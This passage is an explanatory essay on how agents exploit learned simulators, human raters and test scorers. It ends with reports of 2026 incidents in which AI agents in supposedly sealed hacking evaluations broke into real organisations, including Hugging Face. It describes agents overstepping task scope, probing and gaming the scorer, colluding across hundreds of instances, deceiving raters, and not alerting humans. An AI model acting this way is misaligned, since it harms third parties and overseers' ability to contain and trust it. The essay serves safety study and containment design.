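Learned simulators have improved greatly since 2018. Dreamer 4, an agent that Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, practised inside a world model of Minecraft trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It played the real game only when the researchers tested it. In those tests, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its attempts and obtained a diamond, which takes many more steps, in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds by learning only from recordings.

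Dreamer 4 has a safeguard against exploiting its model. In simplified form, its training increases

predicted reward − β × (difference from recorded human behaviour)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A trick like making fireballs disappear would probably require movements that people rarely make, so it would cost the agent more than ordinary play. The penalty also keeps the agent in situations where the model has plenty of data. But it discourages good strategies that people haven't thought of, and those are often the reason for using reinforcement learning.

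Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates worlds from a written description and lets a user or an agent move around in them at 24 frames per second. According to DeepMind, the worlds stay consistent for a few minutes, and the model can remember what it showed up to about a minute ago. Even rare errors add up over that time. If each frame had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an important mistake, the chance of getting through a minute without one would be

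0.999^1440 ≈ 24%

An invented world also has no original to compare it with. Researchers could test the Doom controller in Doom, but if Genie 3 generates an imaginary warehouse and a box vanishes when the agent looks away, there is no real warehouse to check. They can only rely on general expectations, such as that boxes don't vanish. An agent that learned to dispose of boxes by looking away from them would get a high score in this world, but the trick wouldn't work in a real warehouse.

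### Moves that people copied

A game record can affect the world even if nobody deploys the trained policy. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned Go by self-play, rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, its lead researcher David Silver says that over 40 days of training it then dropped some of these in favour of its own. Professionals studied the new patterns, which became normal in top-level Go.

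In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat leading professionals, partly by making bets far larger than the pot, sometimes around $10,000 to win about $100. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play. After the match, the technique became much more popular in high-stakes games.

People don't copy everything a program does. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, learned from Meta's program Diplodocus to abandon his home territory more readily and push into areas that were easier to defend. He refused to copy its full opening for Germany because it committed the player to an alliance too early for his liking, even though he suspected the opening would improve his average results.

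### When an output can carry an exploit

AlphaGo Zero changed how people play Go, but this wasn't an exploit. The training program calculated the score from the moves, before any professional had seen them, so arranging stones to impress, mislead or threaten people would not have raised the score.

A Go program's game records can contain mistakes. A professional who trusted KataGo's judgement of a large looped group would inherit its blind spot. But training didn't select that blind spot for its effect on professionals, and professionals can test a copied move in their own games. They also play by essentially the same rules as the program, whereas an aircraft brake has to work under physical laws that its simulator only approximates.

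A simulated agent can also exploit a person's judgement if that judgement affects its score. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robotic claw to pick up objects, using people's judgements as the reward. A person watched two short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Only video left the simulation, but the exploit worked because the viewers' judgements were used in training.

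Meta's Cicero, which plays Diplomacy and negotiates in writing, influenced people during games. Its designers trained it not to lie about its plans. When an honest message would have hurt its position, a filter blocked the message and Cicero stayed silent. According to Zijlstra, it would often begin the next round by apologising for not seeing the other player's message in time. He presumes it learned this from human players in its training data. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't repeat it too often with the same person.

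Developers can create this kind of feedback without meaning to. If they read the records from many training runs and continue only the runs that look promising, their impressions become part of the selection. The effect is weak if they choose once among ten runs and stronger if they choose every day for a year.

An output can also do damage when no reader's reaction affects the score. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) analysed 400 evolved braking programs and found that none exceeded the limit on the cable's force. Feldt suggested that the cable might be stronger than necessary and that engineers could propose a weaker, cheaper one. This was a reasonable use of a simulator, and it didn't require anyone to install an evolved program. But if the simulator had still recorded enormous forces as zero, the most violent programs would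 have seemed to put no strain on the cable, and the same analysis would have supported buying a weaker one. Measuring the force on a real cable during a few test landings would be a good check before buying a weaker one.

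## Tests meant to be closed that were connected to real systems

In 2026 several organisations discovered that AI agents had been acting on real computers during tests of their hacking skills, some of which were supposed to be sealed. Testers usually give the agent an imitation computer network and ask it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Although the targets are fictional, the test is not a closed simulator if the agent can reach real systems.

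### Anthropic's three incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests used environments belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

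Whether a simulator is closed depends on what the agent's actions can affect, regardless of what anyone believes about it. An agent's beliefs can change which actions it chooses, but not what those actions do.

Anthropic found the incidents only because it searched for them after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. Reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have given only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either. So a long record of tests with no visible problem is weak evidence that the environment is closed.

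It would have been much easier to test the connection itself, for example by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment. Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented the incidents includes checking every internet access path before testing.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. They gained administrator access to several groups of its servers and obtained some private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

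OpenAI had tried to keep these agents off the internet, but it let them install software through a shared service that had internet access. Rushby warned that someone has to check separately what a permitted channel does, and the weakness here was in such a channel. Trying to open a web page from a test machine might not have revealed the problem, so someone also had to check what each service the machine could contact was able to reach.

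OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the same service, and about 700 joined the attack. Each agent's environment therefore included hundreds of other agents.

There had been warnings. According to OpenAI, an agent first got unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such access around that time. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI's security team blocked a route that the agents had used, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. As with KataGo's defences, blocking a known attack gave little evidence about whether others existed.

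Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Fortune (2026) adds that the company didn't know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

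The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Understanding or getting access to the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts was the main motive for about 30. These figures are rough because the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail, and because an agent might have looked for another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

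The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags. But the instructions required them to use one particular weakness in the target software, and the agents expected the scorer to check that they had. Many of the tasks may have been impossible to solve that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

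OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents spent days trying to get around an obstacle that didn't exist, and the attack didn't raise their scores.

AlphaZero's training can reinforce an exploit only if it improves the results, but an agent that plans ahead can try one because it expects a benefit, even if it is wrong. Making sure that an exploit has no benefit therefore won't necessarily stop such an agent from trying it.

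Real payoffs in earlier training may still have contributed. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files, inspect system settings and test the limits of tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour.

### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a related incident that month, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI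 has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI points out that no agent escaped from its *sandbox*, the barrier between the test and AISI's other systems. But no agent tried to escape, so the incident didn't show how strong the barrier was.

| Test | Meant to be closed? | Actually closed? | Effect on real systems or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular, from April | Yes | No | Models broke into three organisations |
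| OpenAI, July | Yes | No | Agents broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| AISI, July | No | No | Agents targeted real developers, with no known harm |

If the agents in these tests had behaved the same way in a closed environment, their behaviour would have been just as bad, but they would have had nobody real to attack and no effect outside the test.

### What the agents believed

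Most of the evidence about what the agents believed comes from the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which may not include everything that affected their behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, the three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a piece of malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. The date was correct, but it may have looked invented because a model's training data ends before people start using the model. The software ran on 15 real systems, installed by automated scanners that Mythos 5 mistook for scripted parts of the test.

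An unreleased research model also assumed at first that its targets were simulated. Later it noticed that a machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real, and it stopped.

Both cases suggest that believing the target was simulated made the attacks more likely. The prompt's false statement about internet access would have been hard to recognise as false, because hacking tests often imitate real systems closely. Suppose an agent is initially 99% sure that a target is simulated, and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the target is real. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:20, so the agent should still be about 83% sure. If it attacks whenever it thinks a simulation is more likely than not, it will attack despite estimating about a 17% chance that the target is a real company.

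Opus 4.7, the oldest of Anthropic's three models, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, but this never led it to stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An agent that recognises a target is real can therefore still wrongly believe it has permission to attack it.

Something similar may have happened in AISI's test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes an agent's reasoning that GitHub, the website hosting the software project, was probably "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have decided that the project's developers were part of the test. AISI says its evidence about what the agents believed is mixed.

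The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have this excuse. They often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that it was allowed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Another refused to take part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read these very long transcripts, so they may have missed some cases.

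Believing they were in a simulation probably contributed to some of the agents' attacks, but agents also attacked without that belief. Nobody seems to have measured how much difference it makes. Anthropic cautions that its three incidents weren't a controlled comparison, and the research model's decision to stop happened in a single run. A better experiment would first confirm that the environment was closed, then give one model the same task many times and tell it in half the runs that the targets were real.

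Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though it says the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour. This is the company's judgement of its own product. When it published its account, it was discussing an independent review with METR.

### Why a Go engine is different

These results are consistent with the claim that an agent playing Go inside a Go engine can exploit only the engine's bugs. The agents in these tests could run programs and send data over a network. They had learned about computers from huge amounts of text, and the testers had asked them to break into something. They were in much the same position as the language models that used a command line to rewrite a chess position, except that these agents could reach more systems.

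Anthropic's misconfiguration would have made almost no difference to AlphaZero. It would still have had only 362 moves, known nothing about the internet, and gained nothing in training from using it. A hacking test has none of these protections, so its network settings matter far more.

### The cost of assuming that a test is closed

Anthropic's false assumption about the network also made it seem safe to remove other protections. The company ran its models without the filters and monitoring it normally uses when it releases them, so that it could measure everything they could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained, and says that the usual safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Anthropic also included the assumption in the prompt, which gave the models a reason to treat real companies as fictional.

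AISI concludes that containment should hold even if a model tests its limits. It is adding finer network access controls, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

The July incident shows why monitoring helps. The agents' unauthorised actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic, by contrast, took about three months to discover its earliest incidents. AISI's task was harder in one respect, because its agents were allowed to use the internet and it had to distinguish suspicious traffic from normal traffic. In a test meant to be closed, any outside connection means something is wrong, so a much simpler alarm would be enough.
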